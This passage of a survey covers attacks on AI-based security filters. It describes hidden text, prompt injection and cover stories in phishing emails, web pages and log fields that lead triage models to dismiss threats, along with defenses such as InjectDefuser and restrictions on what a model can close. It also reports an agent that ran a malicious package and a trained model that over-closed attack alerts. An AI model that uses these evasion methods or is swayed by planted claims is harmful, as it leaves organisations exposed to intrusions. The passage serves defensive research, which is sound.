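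Obfuscation can also make a false explanation harder to reject. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 two harmless JavaScript programs in which some names described the wrong operation. When the code was readable, the model corrected the names. After obfuscation, it kept them in its reconstructed code, even in nine runs where it was instructed to check them. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, it also wrote comments that described the operation correctly beside the wrong name. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead of a cleaned-up copy, the wrong names survived in at most 20% of runs. The model didn't judge whether the programs were safe, so the study doesn't show that false names would change such a judgment. But an analyst who skimmed the reconstructed code and trusted its names would have misunderstood it.

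## Phishing emails and web pages written for AI filters

A phishing email has to get past a filter and then fool a person. Most emails, like web pages, consist of HTML, which combines text with instructions for displaying it. These instructions can hide text from the recipient, but a filter may still read it in the HTML source. Phishers use hidden text to influence filters, mostly by including harmless material and occasionally by giving orders to an AI model.

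### Text that only the filter reads

Display instructions can make text too small to see, match its color to the background or place it outside the visible area. HTML comments never appear on screen. A phisher can therefore show the recipient an urgent request for a password while giving the filter several paragraphs about something else. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026), a study of phishing web pages, calls this difference "perceptual asymmetry". The attacker can write anything in the hidden text as long as it does not break the page or attract the victim's attention.

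Cisco Talos demonstrated the effect on a real phishing email that imitated Outlook. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read the full HTML source and described the email's intent as neutral. After a little hidden text was added, it described the intent as positive. In a second test, hidden text made the model classify the email as an attempt to schedule a meeting instead of a request for action. Two demonstrations on one email don't show how often this works. But in a pipeline like Red Canary's, where a language model judges features such as intent, an error could affect the verdict.

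### Comparing the two versions

The defender can compare both versions of the message. A filter can display the email in a safe environment, take a screenshot and extract the visible text. Microsoft (2026) describes this as one of the methods in Defender for Office 365, its email security product. The recipient will not see any text that is in the source but missing from the screenshot.

The filter can then delete the hidden text before the model reads the message, as Talos recommends. It can also treat the difference between the visible message and its source as evidence of phishing. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) advises companies to use tools that expose such differences.

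Hidden text alone is weak evidence, however, because legitimate senders use it too. Talos gives the example of marketing emails, which may contain invisible tracking images or include several layouts and display only the one that suits the recipient's device. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* also lists footers and accessibility markup, and warns that flagging all hidden text would give analysts too many false alarms. Talos found hidden content much more often in spam than in legitimate mail during the summer of 2025, but it searched only emails whose classification customers had corrected, which may not resemble ordinary mail.

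The two companies' findings are compatible. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, 1,000 of them phishing, and hidden text appears in 60% of the phishing emails and 10% of the legitimate ones. Blocking every email with hidden text would stop 600 phishing emails and 9,900 legitimate ones. Mimecast therefore recommends combining this sign with others, such as the sender's reputation and usual formatting.

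Removing hidden text also does not stop some attacks. Koide and colleagues point out that people ignore footers and faint or tiny print, but a model may treat this text as ordinary evidence. The text is technically visible, so it also appears in a screenshot.

### Innocent text in current mail

Most of the hidden text that companies have reported in recent phishing contains no instructions for AI filters. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two typical examples in May 2026. One email was a fake warning that the recipient's cloud storage was about to expire, with the text of a real Adidas newsletter hidden in its source. The other imitated a health insurance announcement and contained a hidden conversation from a romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott think the attackers hoped an AI filter would mistake the emails for a newsletter or a story from a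 subscription service.

Sublime's product caught both emails. It detected the first from signs that the newsletter text didn't change, such as brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a sender who had never written before. Sublime's AI analyst also recognized the story in the second email as irrelevant material meant to evade filters.

Bertiger and Wescott write that overt commands to an AI, the kind that usually makes headlines, account for less than 1% of what they see, but they don't say how many messages this figure is based on. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases of the innocent-text method in one week. He added, "We did not see it work," though he could imagine a situation where it would.

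Barracuda reports that between April and July 2026 it detected more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text, such as random stories and project notes. All were part of a campaign that offered rewards, points and gift cards from retailers. A campaign can send the same text many times, so this count of messages is not comparable with Wescott's count of unique cases.

Sublime and Barracuda sell email filters, and both describe attacks their products detected. Their reports are good evidence that phishers use hidden text, but they can't show how many such messages got through.

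The reports also don't establish that the phishers had language models in mind. Spammers were padding messages with innocent words 20 years ago, and hidden text may still work on older filters. Sublime's AI analyst described the hidden story as an attempt to evade spam filters, without mentioning AI. But phishers have a growing reason to consider AI. In a Mimecast survey that IT Brew cites, 55% of organizations used AI to detect threats, up from 46% a year earlier.

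Language models have made padding easier, whatever the target. Barracuda observes that a phisher can now generate a different harmless story for every email at almost no cost. A filter then has no repeated passage to search for.

### Commands in current mail

Emails that explicitly address an AI are rarer, but researchers have found several. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, August 2025) describes a phishing email about an expiring Gmail password that appeared to contain hidden instructions for AI security tools.

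A clearer case dates from September 6, 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* relays an account from StrongestLayer, another email security company. The email was disguised as an invoice from Booking.com. Its hidden text contained instructions for a language model to classify the message as benign, and supplied a ready-made assessment of it as an ordinary, low-risk invoice. It also contained irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse language-detection software.

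The attached file exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, then downloaded a second file. That file also contained text for a language model, so the attackers had prepared for AI analysis at two stages. StrongestLayer describes the campaign as an attempt to evade AI scanners, but SC Media does not name any scanner that the campaign evaded.

The following year, Sublime found the campaign that *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes. The emails came from compromised business accounts and led through several redirects to a page that stole passwords. They also contained a small passage, below the visible request and a long blank space, that resembled an AI assistant's background notes about its user's open browser tabs. Scholten and Filar think the attackers wanted a security model to mistake the passage for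 its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. Sublime's AI analyst flagged the emails as malicious.

Scholten and Filar mention that part of the passage could instead be a tracking mark or a signal for the phishing page. The passage might also be there by accident. It begins with what looks like a request about how to format an email, so the attacker may have written the message with a browser's AI assistant and pasted part of the exchange into it.

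### How common such messages are

Companies define prompt injection differently. Sublime uses the term for hidden innocent text as well as for commands. Mimecast reserves it for text that a model is meant to read as an instruction, and calls most other hidden text "scanner evasion". Under Mimecast's definition, almost none of Sublime's cases would count as prompt injection.

Counting emails that contain suspicious characters can overstate the number of attacks. Microsoft researchers wrote a search rule for a group of invisible characters that had become known as a way to hide instructions for AI. At first, the rule also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining matches were still harmless messages from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers.

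The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI. A phishing campaign that advertised business loans was inserting the characters into words such as "funding". Recipients saw the whole word, but a filter searching for it might miss it. The campaign used this method for about three months, almost entirely on weekdays, and reached 2.37 million messages on its busiest day.

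Over 99% of the messages triggered defenses that did not depend on the invisible characters, such as checks on sender and link reputation. The characters also made the campaign easy to identify, because ordinary mail almost never contains them.

Judging from the matches before the campaign, well under 21,000 messages a day in the mail that Microsoft examined contained AI instructions hidden in this way. This rough upper limit doesn't cover other hiding methods. Microsoft evidently expects more attempts, since its *MC1422060* (2026) announced a feature that detects emails written to manipulate AI assistants and quarantines those detected with the highest confidence.

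Google looked for similar text in monthly archives of two to three billion public web pages. Its researchers searched for common phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI tools away. The malicious examples were few and simple, but their number rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google had no category for phishing pages that try to mislead a filter.

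This is only modest evidence that such pages are rare, because the archive mainly contains static websites and phishing pages often disappear quickly. However, Koide and colleagues also searched real phishing sites and found no clear example.

### *Clouding the Mirror*

Koide and colleagues therefore created their own examples. They built imitation login pages for ten brands, including Microsoft, Amazon and WhatsApp. They wrote 25 messages to the model and placed each one in eight locations on each page, such as comments, page descriptions, hidden sections and images, which produced 2,000 pages. Each model received the HTML source, a screenshot and the web address, and had to decide whether the page was phishing.

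Each page had a random, meaningless domain name, which should have made it easy to recognize as phishing. Without the planted messages, all four models identified all ten pages as phishing in every trial. The researchers then tried three versions of the request. One only asked whether the page was phishing, another gave detailed instructions from earlier research, and the third used their own defense, InjectDefuser. The table shows how often the planted messages succeeded.

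| Model | Simple request | Detailed instructions | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

Detailed instructions made GPT-5 much less vulnerable but made Grok 4 Fast more vulnerable. InjectDefuser gave the best result for every model, though Llama 4 Maverick still failed on most of the pages. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

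These rates count any answer other than "phishing" as a success for the attacker, including refusals and output that software cannot read. Some of the messages were designed to produce such answers by including forbidden subjects, as in the malware with refusal triggers, by asking for a different output format, or by demanding very long answers. In several cases the model's explanation mentioned signs of phishing although its formal answer was unusable. The rates therefore overstate how many pages would get past a system that blocks a page when the model gives no usable answer.

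### Why claims of training worked best

The most effective messages described the page as harmless, for example as part of a university's security training or a research project. With the simple request, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Messages that gave the model a new role, such as an inexperienced user, also worked well.

Claiming that a page is part of a training exercise probably works because it explains everything suspicious about the page. A realistic phishing exercise would also copy a company's logo, use the wrong domain and ask for a password. The cover stories that Choi and colleagues added to malware also worked best when they explained the suspicious features. The claim is plausible because real phishing exercises exist, but nothing on the page can confirm it. The organization running an exercise can confirm it because it knows which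 domains it is using.

Hidden text generally had more effect than text in the displayed page. Faint or tiny text worked better on models that were good at reading images, because weaker models often could not read it. Better vision therefore lets a model read more of the attacker's text, though it may also help the model recognize a copied logo.

Even the web address can influence the verdict. The researchers put short claims or commands in the addresses of ten otherwise unchanged pages, producing 200 examples. With the simple request, these succeeded 20% of the time against GPT-5 and 33.5% against Grok 4 Fast, but never against Gemma 3. InjectDefuser stopped all of them for GPT-5. For Grok 4 Fast, it did worse than the detailed instructions, letting 8% succeed compared with 2%.

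Some phishing detectors ask a model only narrow questions, such as whether a page requests a password or which brand it imitates. Koide and colleagues tested both questions on 40 pages with faint planted text. The attacks succeeded up to 25% of the time on the password question and up to 12.5% on the brand question. Sometimes the model identified the brand as an invented organization named in the planted text. The rates are rough because the sample was small, but they show that narrow questions do not prevent these attacks.

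### How InjectDefuser works

InjectDefuser combines three measures:

- **Stricter instructions.** The request marks where the page's content begins and ends with an identifier that the attacker cannot predict. It tells the model not to follow anything inside those marks or be swayed by claims that the page is for research, education or demonstration. It also splits the web address into parts, so that the real domain stands out.
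- **A list of genuine domains.** Software guesses the brand from the page's title and description, looks up the domains that the brand really uses, and adds them to the request.
- **A check on the answer.** Software confirms that the model's answer has the required form. It repairs small errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation.

The list of domains gives the model independent evidence about the brand, but the verdict still depends on how the model interprets that evidence. The software also infers the brand from a title and description that the attacker writes, and someone has to keep the list up to date. Koide and colleagues tested the three measures only together, so their results do not show how much each one contributes.

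The instructions also name the kinds of false claim used in the test. Naming them is sensible, but the results may therefore overstate how well the defense would handle other kinds. The test did not include attackers who adapt to the defense.

The test used 25 real phishing pages that all the models had recognized. Adding three kinds of text to each page, in three types of location, produced 225 altered pages. The test also measured false alarms on 250 legitimate but little-known websites. The table compares the simple request with InjectDefuser.

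| Model | Attack success on real pages | False alarms on legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% → 8.9% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% → 25.8% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% → 48.0% | 2.0% → 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% → 20.4% | 6.5% → 25.2% |

With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 failed on 20 of the 225 altered real pages (8.9%), compared with 5 of the 2,000 artificial ones (0.3%). The choice of attacks probably doesn't explain the difference, because about 800 of the artificial pages used the same kinds of text in the same types of location, and GPT-5 failed on at most five of those. Something about the real pages seems to have made the attacks more effective. A company that relied on the 0.3% figure would have greatly overestimated its protection. The other three models did about as well on the real pages as on the artificial ones, or better.

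Gemma 3 improved, but it also wrongly flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites. Part of its resistance to the attacks may therefore reflect a greater tendency to flag any page. This trade-off is not inevitable, because GPT-5's false alarms stayed at about three sites in 250.

The defense is fast and cheap enough for many uses. With GPT-5, it took about 3 of the 14.65 seconds needed to process each site, and the extra text in the request cost less than a tenth of a cent.

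### Rewritten phishing emails

An attacker may not need hidden text if better writing makes the visible message look legitimate. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, started with 200 phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all detected. They had GPT-4o rewrite the emails in professional language without changing what the emails asked for, then discarded failed rewrites. Of the remaining 189 emails, GPT-4o missed 8 (4.2%), Claude missed 24 (12.7%) and Grok-3 missed none.

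Rewriting a phishing email removes some of the signs that models use to detect it. One set of instructions in the study listed five signs of phishing, including poor grammar and unprofessional structure. A polished email lacks those two, but it still asks for the password or contains the suspicious link. The models judged only the text, so a filter that also checks the sender and opens the links would have more evidence.

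Grok-3's perfect score is less impressive given that it wrongly flagged 24.1% of legitimate emails in a separate test on ordinary English emails, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude. When the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, all three models raised more false alarms, and Claude's average rate rose to 24.1%. Translation did not make the models miss more phishing, but the test included only nine phishing emails per language.

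Older classifiers face a similar problem. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that corrects spelling and separates run-together words before classifying an email. This counters deliberate misspellings, but a well-written email has none to correct. The filter was 94.26% accurate on emails from later years than its training data; labeling every email in that test legitimate would have scored 83%.

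That result may overstate how well the filter works. All the legitimate emails came from the energy company Enron and were written between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing emails dated from 2005 to 2024. A classifier could tell many of them apart by recognizing Enron's business or the period, a shortcut like those that misled earlier malware classifiers.

Hasan and colleagues also planted the same command in 1,000 original phishing emails. GPT-4o then missed 4.2% of the emails, Claude 1.3% and Grok-3 12.3%. They call these figures attack success rates but do not report how many of these emails each model missed without the command, so the command may not have caused all the errors. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of 10–40% for its attacks, which is higher than most of its results.

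The researchers added each of six commands separately to the 189 rewritten emails, making 1,134 new emails. Claude missed 12.7% of the rewritten emails without a command and 2.9% of those with one. GPT-4o's miss rate fell from 4.2% to 1.1%, while Grok-3's rose from zero to 1.6%. The commands seem to have helped Claude and GPT-4o catch emails they would otherwise have passed as legitimate.

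## Attacker-written text in security logs and alerts

Security logs are the records that computers keep of requests, logins, commands and connections. Normally only the defender's staff and software read them, so an intruder who writes for a model that reads logs does not have to hide the text from the target, as a phisher writing for an AI email filter usually does.

By design, logs include text that intruders wrote. When someone probes a website for weaknesses, the server records the address they requested and how their browser identified itself. A failed login leaves the username the person typed, and a command on a hijacked machine may leave its full text. Defenders can't leave these details out because analysts need them to work out what happened. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both the attack and a message to the model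 that will analyze it.

Text that an attacker plants in a log has to survive the software that shortens and reformats log entries. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* catalogued the fields whose text survives in a working enterprise system and tested which of them could steer the AI agents built on it. At least one commercial product has repeated such text to its users. Google's Gemini Cloud Assist included a researcher's message from a logged request in its summary of the log, according to Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025). Google then changed how the product displays links.

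### Labels and summaries

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini on invented log entries that followed the format of two public datasets. Each test used 200 entries, 80 of them harmless and 120 with signs of an attack, such as password guessing. The researchers added a short text to one attacker-controlled field in every malicious entry. They used four kinds of text:

- direct commands to disregard earlier instructions,
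- commands that looked like encoded data,
- false authority, meaning notes that claimed to come from the security team,
- forged structure, meaning text that imitated the system's own formatting or an analyst's finished verdict.

The model's task was to label each entry, summarize it or recommend a response. The researchers tested every combination with a bare prompt and with each of three defenses, for a total of 48 conditions. The first defense marked each field as untrusted data. The second combined this marking with a filter for suspicious phrases, and the third combined it with a fixed set of permitted answers.

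Neither kind of command ever got a malicious entry labeled benign. The other two kinds of text often worked:

| Defense | Labels, false authority | Labels, forged structure | Summaries, false authority | Summaries, forged structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% |
| Marking | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% |
| Marking and phrase filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% |
| Marking and fixed answers | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% |

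Pandey and Bhujang measured success only on entries with added text, so they did not directly measure how often the model would have mislabeled entries without it. The failed commands provide a rough baseline, since the model labeled none of the 120 malicious entries containing them benign. False authority therefore probably caused nearly all of the 68%.

Averaged over all the tests, attack success fell from 26.6% with the bare prompt to 11.8% with fixed answers, the strongest defense overall. Half of the tests used commands, which hardly ever worked and so lowered both averages. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. Marking the fields without fixing the answers worked better against false authority, which succeeded 15% of the time when the researchers only marked the fields and 33% when they also fixed the permitted answers. Pandey and Bhujang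 suggest that the false claim has already influenced the model by the time it chooses an answer, and that having fewer answers to choose from pushes more of the doubtful cases towards benign.

Under the bare prompt, attacks succeeded more often on average against summaries (38%) than against labels (21%). Writing a summary requires the model to decide what to mention, while labeling only requires it to choose among a few words. When forged structure misled the model, it typically left the attack out of its summary, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. By the researchers' count, none of these summaries explicitly called the entry benign, so a monitor that looked only for that wording would have missed them all. This count may be unreliable, because the one example they print does call the entry benign. The comparison between summaries and labels also favors labels somewhat,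 because an omission counted as a failure in a summary but had no equivalent in a label.

A misleading summary can also cause harm when another tool acts on it. SC Media reports on a demonstration in which Seer, an assistant that analyzes software errors, took an attacker's text from an error report and returned it as its own finding. The coding tool Cursor acted on the finding and ran a malicious package. Cursor might have treated the raw error report as untrusted, but it received the text as another tool's analysis.

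GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, was already old when the study appeared in May 2026, and the log entries were synthetic. The researchers also show how quickly such results go out of date. They built a simple simulator from earlier findings on prompt injection, which predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of malicious entries under the bare prompt, but the commands suppressed none when tested on the real model.

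### Results on other models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. The models carried out planted commands in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. Models that recognized blunt commands often followed text that resembled routine maintenance notes. Three prompt-injection filters caught at most one of 32 planted texts inside logs, although they detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format.

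These agents had been told to fix problems, so they had a reason to look for instructions in what they read. When Shah told them only to investigate and report, seven of the eight followed planted commands in fewer than 2% of trials. A triage model's job is closer to investigating and reporting, but it can still report a false conclusion.

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average success rate of 83.4% across three production models. The attacks had four aims, including creating false alarms and extracting information as well as hiding activity, so the figure isn't comparable with the 26.6% for GPT-4o mini. When input filters, stricter prompts and output checks were combined, 8.4% of the attacks still worked.

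### A simulated company

In a company, detection rules decide which events reach the model, and an attack often leaves traces in several logs. A wrong answer about one entry may therefore matter a great deal or not at all. Canale, whose study also includes the 2026 tests of MalConv, examined this whole process in a simulated company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The company had 200 people, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log, which recorded about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

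Analysts can investigate only so many alerts, so Canale mainly measured how many attacks each method found within ten false alarms a day, working down from the highest-scored alerts. Simple rules that match known patterns detected 73% of the attacks, but they raised 4,640 false alarms a day and found nothing within the limit. A method that adds up weak signals about the same person or device, giving less weight to common ones, found 49% within the limit. The best method found 71%. It also used rules tuned to the company and passed risk between linked people, devices and services.

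Canale then sent the alerts from the 49% method to a language model in a two-day simulation with 73 attacks. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, plus facts from company records, such as a person's role and whether they were on call. It was instructed to treat every field as untrusted data. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

| Stage | False alarms a day | Attacks with an alert still open |
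|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 32.7 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with a decision policy | 7.3 | 28 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms. They also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31% to 44%), which left nothing in the analysts' queue about those attacks. The error rate per alert was higher, with the models closing 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that gave them evidence of an attack (36% to 53%). Some attacks stayed in the queue despite these errors because the models left other alerts about them open.

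The decision policy let the model close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software had scored the alert's risk below 0.9. This prevented flash-lite from dismissing 6 of the 17 attacks it would otherwise have dismissed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

### Retries with feedback

Few of these losses can have come from planted commands. Canale compared the same attacks with and without commands in the fields an attacker could write. When every such field contained a command, flash-lite closed one attack because of the commands but kept three that it would otherwise have closed. The commands did not cause Gemini 4 to close any attacks, and it judged some more severely when they were present.

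An adaptive attacker did better. Another language model wrote text for the attacker-controlled fields, saw only the resulting verdict, and tried again if the attack was still open. The rows for one or more attempts exclude attacks that the triage model had already closed by itself.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without added text | 19 | 4 |
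| Closed within one attempt | 6 of 27 | 4 of 24 |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 of 27 | 4 of 24 |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 of 27 | Not tested |
| Closed despite the decision policy | 8 of 27 (eight attempts) | 2 of 24 (four attempts) |

The texts that worked were cover stories, which presented the activity as authorized debugging, an automatic health check or scheduled maintenance.

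Retries helped a lot against flash-lite, but some of that gain may be luck. In the paired test of planted commands, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the commands. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of closing an alert, eight attempts would close 57% of alerts without any deception, almost the same share that Canale measured. Luck probably explains less of the gain than this calculation suggests, because verdicts can change in either direction and a repeated run on unchanged alerts gave identical answers. Retrying with neutral text would have shown how much of the gain was luck.

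Real intruders would rarely see the model's verdict. They might infer it from whether anyone locks them out, but by then a retry may be impossible. The single-attempt results, 22% for flash-lite and 17% for Gemini 4, are therefore a better guide to what most intruders could expect. Failed attempts also carry a risk, since the model called the activity malicious in more than 80% of all attempts. A defender could treat a run of odd explanations from one account as a warning in itself.

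### Untrusted data can still be believed

The model followed Canale's instruction to treat log fields as data, but it still accepted false claims in them. Marking text as untrusted means the model shouldn't obey it, but doesn't show whether the text is true.

The GPT-4o mini results fit this explanation fairly well. Marking the fields greatly reduced the effect of false authority on labels, perhaps because those notes combined a claim with a request for a benign verdict. It reduced the effect on summaries much less. However, neither study isolates the effect of marking on commands. GPT-4o mini ignored direct commands when labeling even with the bare prompt, and Canale used the same instructions in every triage request.

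Facts from outside the log can help the model check a story. When Canale removed the company records, the share of attacks that flash-lite left open fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. The records covered roles, working hours, on-call status and devices, but not maintenance tickets. Without access to the ticket system, a model can only judge whether a ticket number looks plausible, but ordinary software with access could look it up.

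### Limiting what the model can close

Canale's complete pipeline improved the alerts that reached the model and restricted its authority over them. It worked in four steps:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program escaping from its isolated environment, went straight to analysts.
2. The method that passes risk between linked people, devices and services combined the remaining signals into alerts.
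3. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went to analysts without the model seeing them.
4. Gemini 4 judged the rest and could close an alert only with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Canale ran this pipeline on three two-day simulations, then on three fresh ones generated after fixing its design.

| | First three simulations | Fresh simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected before the model | 127 of 209 (61%) | 128 of 216 (59%) |
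| False alarms a day, before → after the model | 17.8 → 5.8 | 20.0 → 5.8 |
| Detected attacks that the model erased | 0 | 4 |
| Attacks with an alert still open | 61% | 57% |
| Familiar attack types detected before the model | 113 of 128 (88%) | 112 of 133 (84%) |
| Unseen attack types detected before the model | 14 of 81 (17%) | 16 of 83 (19%) |

Every detected attack in the first three simulations reached analysts, even though Gemini 4 mistakenly closed 109 of the 395 alerts that showed it evidence of an attack. This was because 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided, and each of the other 25 kept at least one open alert. In the fresh simulations, this protection failed four times.

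Better detection mattered more than the restrictions on the model. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks open when it judged alerts from the simpler detection method and 67% in the complete pipeline, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. Across the first three simulations, the confidence and risk limits stopped Gemini 4 from erasing four attacks and added 2.5 false alarms a day.

The adaptive attacker also had fewer cases to try, because only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model had a field where the attacker could write. When Canale scored these eight again, Gemini 4 closed one before the attacker had added anything, because its answers vary between runs. The attacker tried cover stories on the other seven, with four rounds of feedback, and erased none. It got the targeted alert closed in two of them, but each attack had another alert that it couldn't reach.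 Seven cases are too few to show that the pipeline is safe, since an attacker with a true success rate of 35% would still fail all seven times about 5% of the time.

The results were weakest for unseen attack types, which Canale wrote after tuning the detection rules. The rules missed more than 80% of these attacks, and those they missed never reached the model. An intruder would therefore gain more at this company from an unfamiliar method than from a convincing innocent explanation.

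The simulation was also unusually favorable to the defender. Every system kept complete logs, and company records linked each device to its owner. Real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory came from a single source and had no such links. On those records, Canale's pipelines detected a team playing the attackers only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day. The simulated company also suffered about 49 attacks a day. With Gemini 4 in place, its analysts still received about 124 alerts a day, most of them about real attacks. At a real company, nearly all activity would be harmless, so the mix of alerts would be very different.

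### Ordinary mistakes

Canale's retry experiment shows that a model's ordinary errors are easily mistaken for successful deception. After eight attempts, flash-lite had closed 34 of the 46 attacks, but it would have closed 19 of those without any added text. Gemini 4 closed eight of 28, and would have closed four of those without added text. Shah found a similar problem in agents that repair faults. Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on logs that contained no attack, so it runs planted commands partly because it tends to act on any text it is given.

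In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, and found that they missed many attacks even when no deception was involved. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions during its review but reversed 79 right ones, while another corrected 25 and reversed 132. The first of these designs usually changed its decision without finding any new records. The simplest design, which made at most three searches, had the best overall balance of missed attacks and false alarms and used the least computing.

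Most of these errors depended on how each design investigated. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one design, but only 32 were caught by all five. Four designs also found fewer records before closing an alert than before sending one to an analyst, even though nobody reviews the decision to close an alert.

Other models make the opposite mistake and flag harmless activity as an attack. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) divided system logs into sections and asked five models whether each section showed an attack. On logs from a large public dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both recognized all five attacks, but Gemini also flagged 116 of the 145 harmless sections, while GPT-5 flagged 12. The false alarms often involved unusual names or large amounts of activity. A model that flags most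 harmless sections would do little to reduce analysts' work, even though it might seem hard to deceive.

Training can make a model close too many alerts. After Canale trained a small model on labeled alerts, it wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types that were not in its training data. Further training with reinforcement learning raised that rate to between 43% and 86% across six runs. A second round of the original training, used instead of reinforcement learning, lowered it to 13%.

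The rewards may explain the increase. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that an alert is an attack, the average rewards are:

- closing: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*
- review: 0.5*p*

Closing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, so the rewards favored closing an alert with a 30% chance of being an attack. Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because a fivefold penalty for closing attacks reduced the problem in one run but not in another. The trained models also gave a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, so the confidence limit in the decision policy was useless for them.

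AIDA, which Tsegai and colleagues designed to reduce these errors, divides the work among several agents. One investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. On the main set of alerts, the third agent changed 31 verdicts, all correctly, but every change removed a false alarm and none caught a missed attack. In a smaller test, the investigating agent alone caught as many attacks as the full design. The drop in missed attacks, to 3.1%, therefore seems to come mainly from how AIDA gathers evidence. In a second scenario with different kinds of attack, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts.

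AIDA closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to rule out an attack. This is a sensible remedy for agents that treat finding nothing as proof that the activity was harmless. But a false explanation planted in a log field can look like positive evidence, and all three agents would read it. Tsegai and colleagues did not test planted text, so AIDA's low error rate on ordinary alerts is weak evidence of how it would handle such an attack.

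## Limits on what any detector can guarantee

An error rate such as AIDA's describes how one system handled the attacks in one experiment, while mathematical results can apply to every possible detector. Some depend on logic alone, and others on statistics or on how much computation a task requires. People often cite these results as proof of more than they establish.

### A program that contradicts its detector

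The oldest result is from Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987), which showed that no program can identify every virus without error. By Cohen's definition, a virus spreads by changing other programs so that they carry a copy of it, which need not be identical to the original.

Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers whether the program is a virus. It would then be possible to write a program, C, that runs D on C itself and does the opposite of what D's answer implies:

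- If D answers that C is a virus, C infects nothing. C is then not a virus, and D is wrong.
- If D answers that C is not a virus, C infects other programs. C is then a virus, and D is wrong again.

Suppose a program runs a detector, D, on itself and infects other programs only if D judges it harmless. D is wrong whichever answer it gives, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Watching programs run doesn't avoid the problem. Fred Cohen pointed out that viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs, and that some infect only after receiving particular inputs. A detector would have to recognize those inputs beforehand, which raises the same problem.

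The argument has a small gap, which Selçuk, Orhan and Batur describe in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*. If D were itself a virus, it could correctly answer that C is one. Fred Cohen gave a more formal proof in 1989 by showing that a perfect virus detector could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

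Fred Cohen still thought that a suitable detector could find any particular virus, and that a suitable virus could get past any particular detector. In an earlier version of the text, *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he compared this to a saying from the American West that there "ain't a horse that can't be rode" and no rider who can't be thrown.

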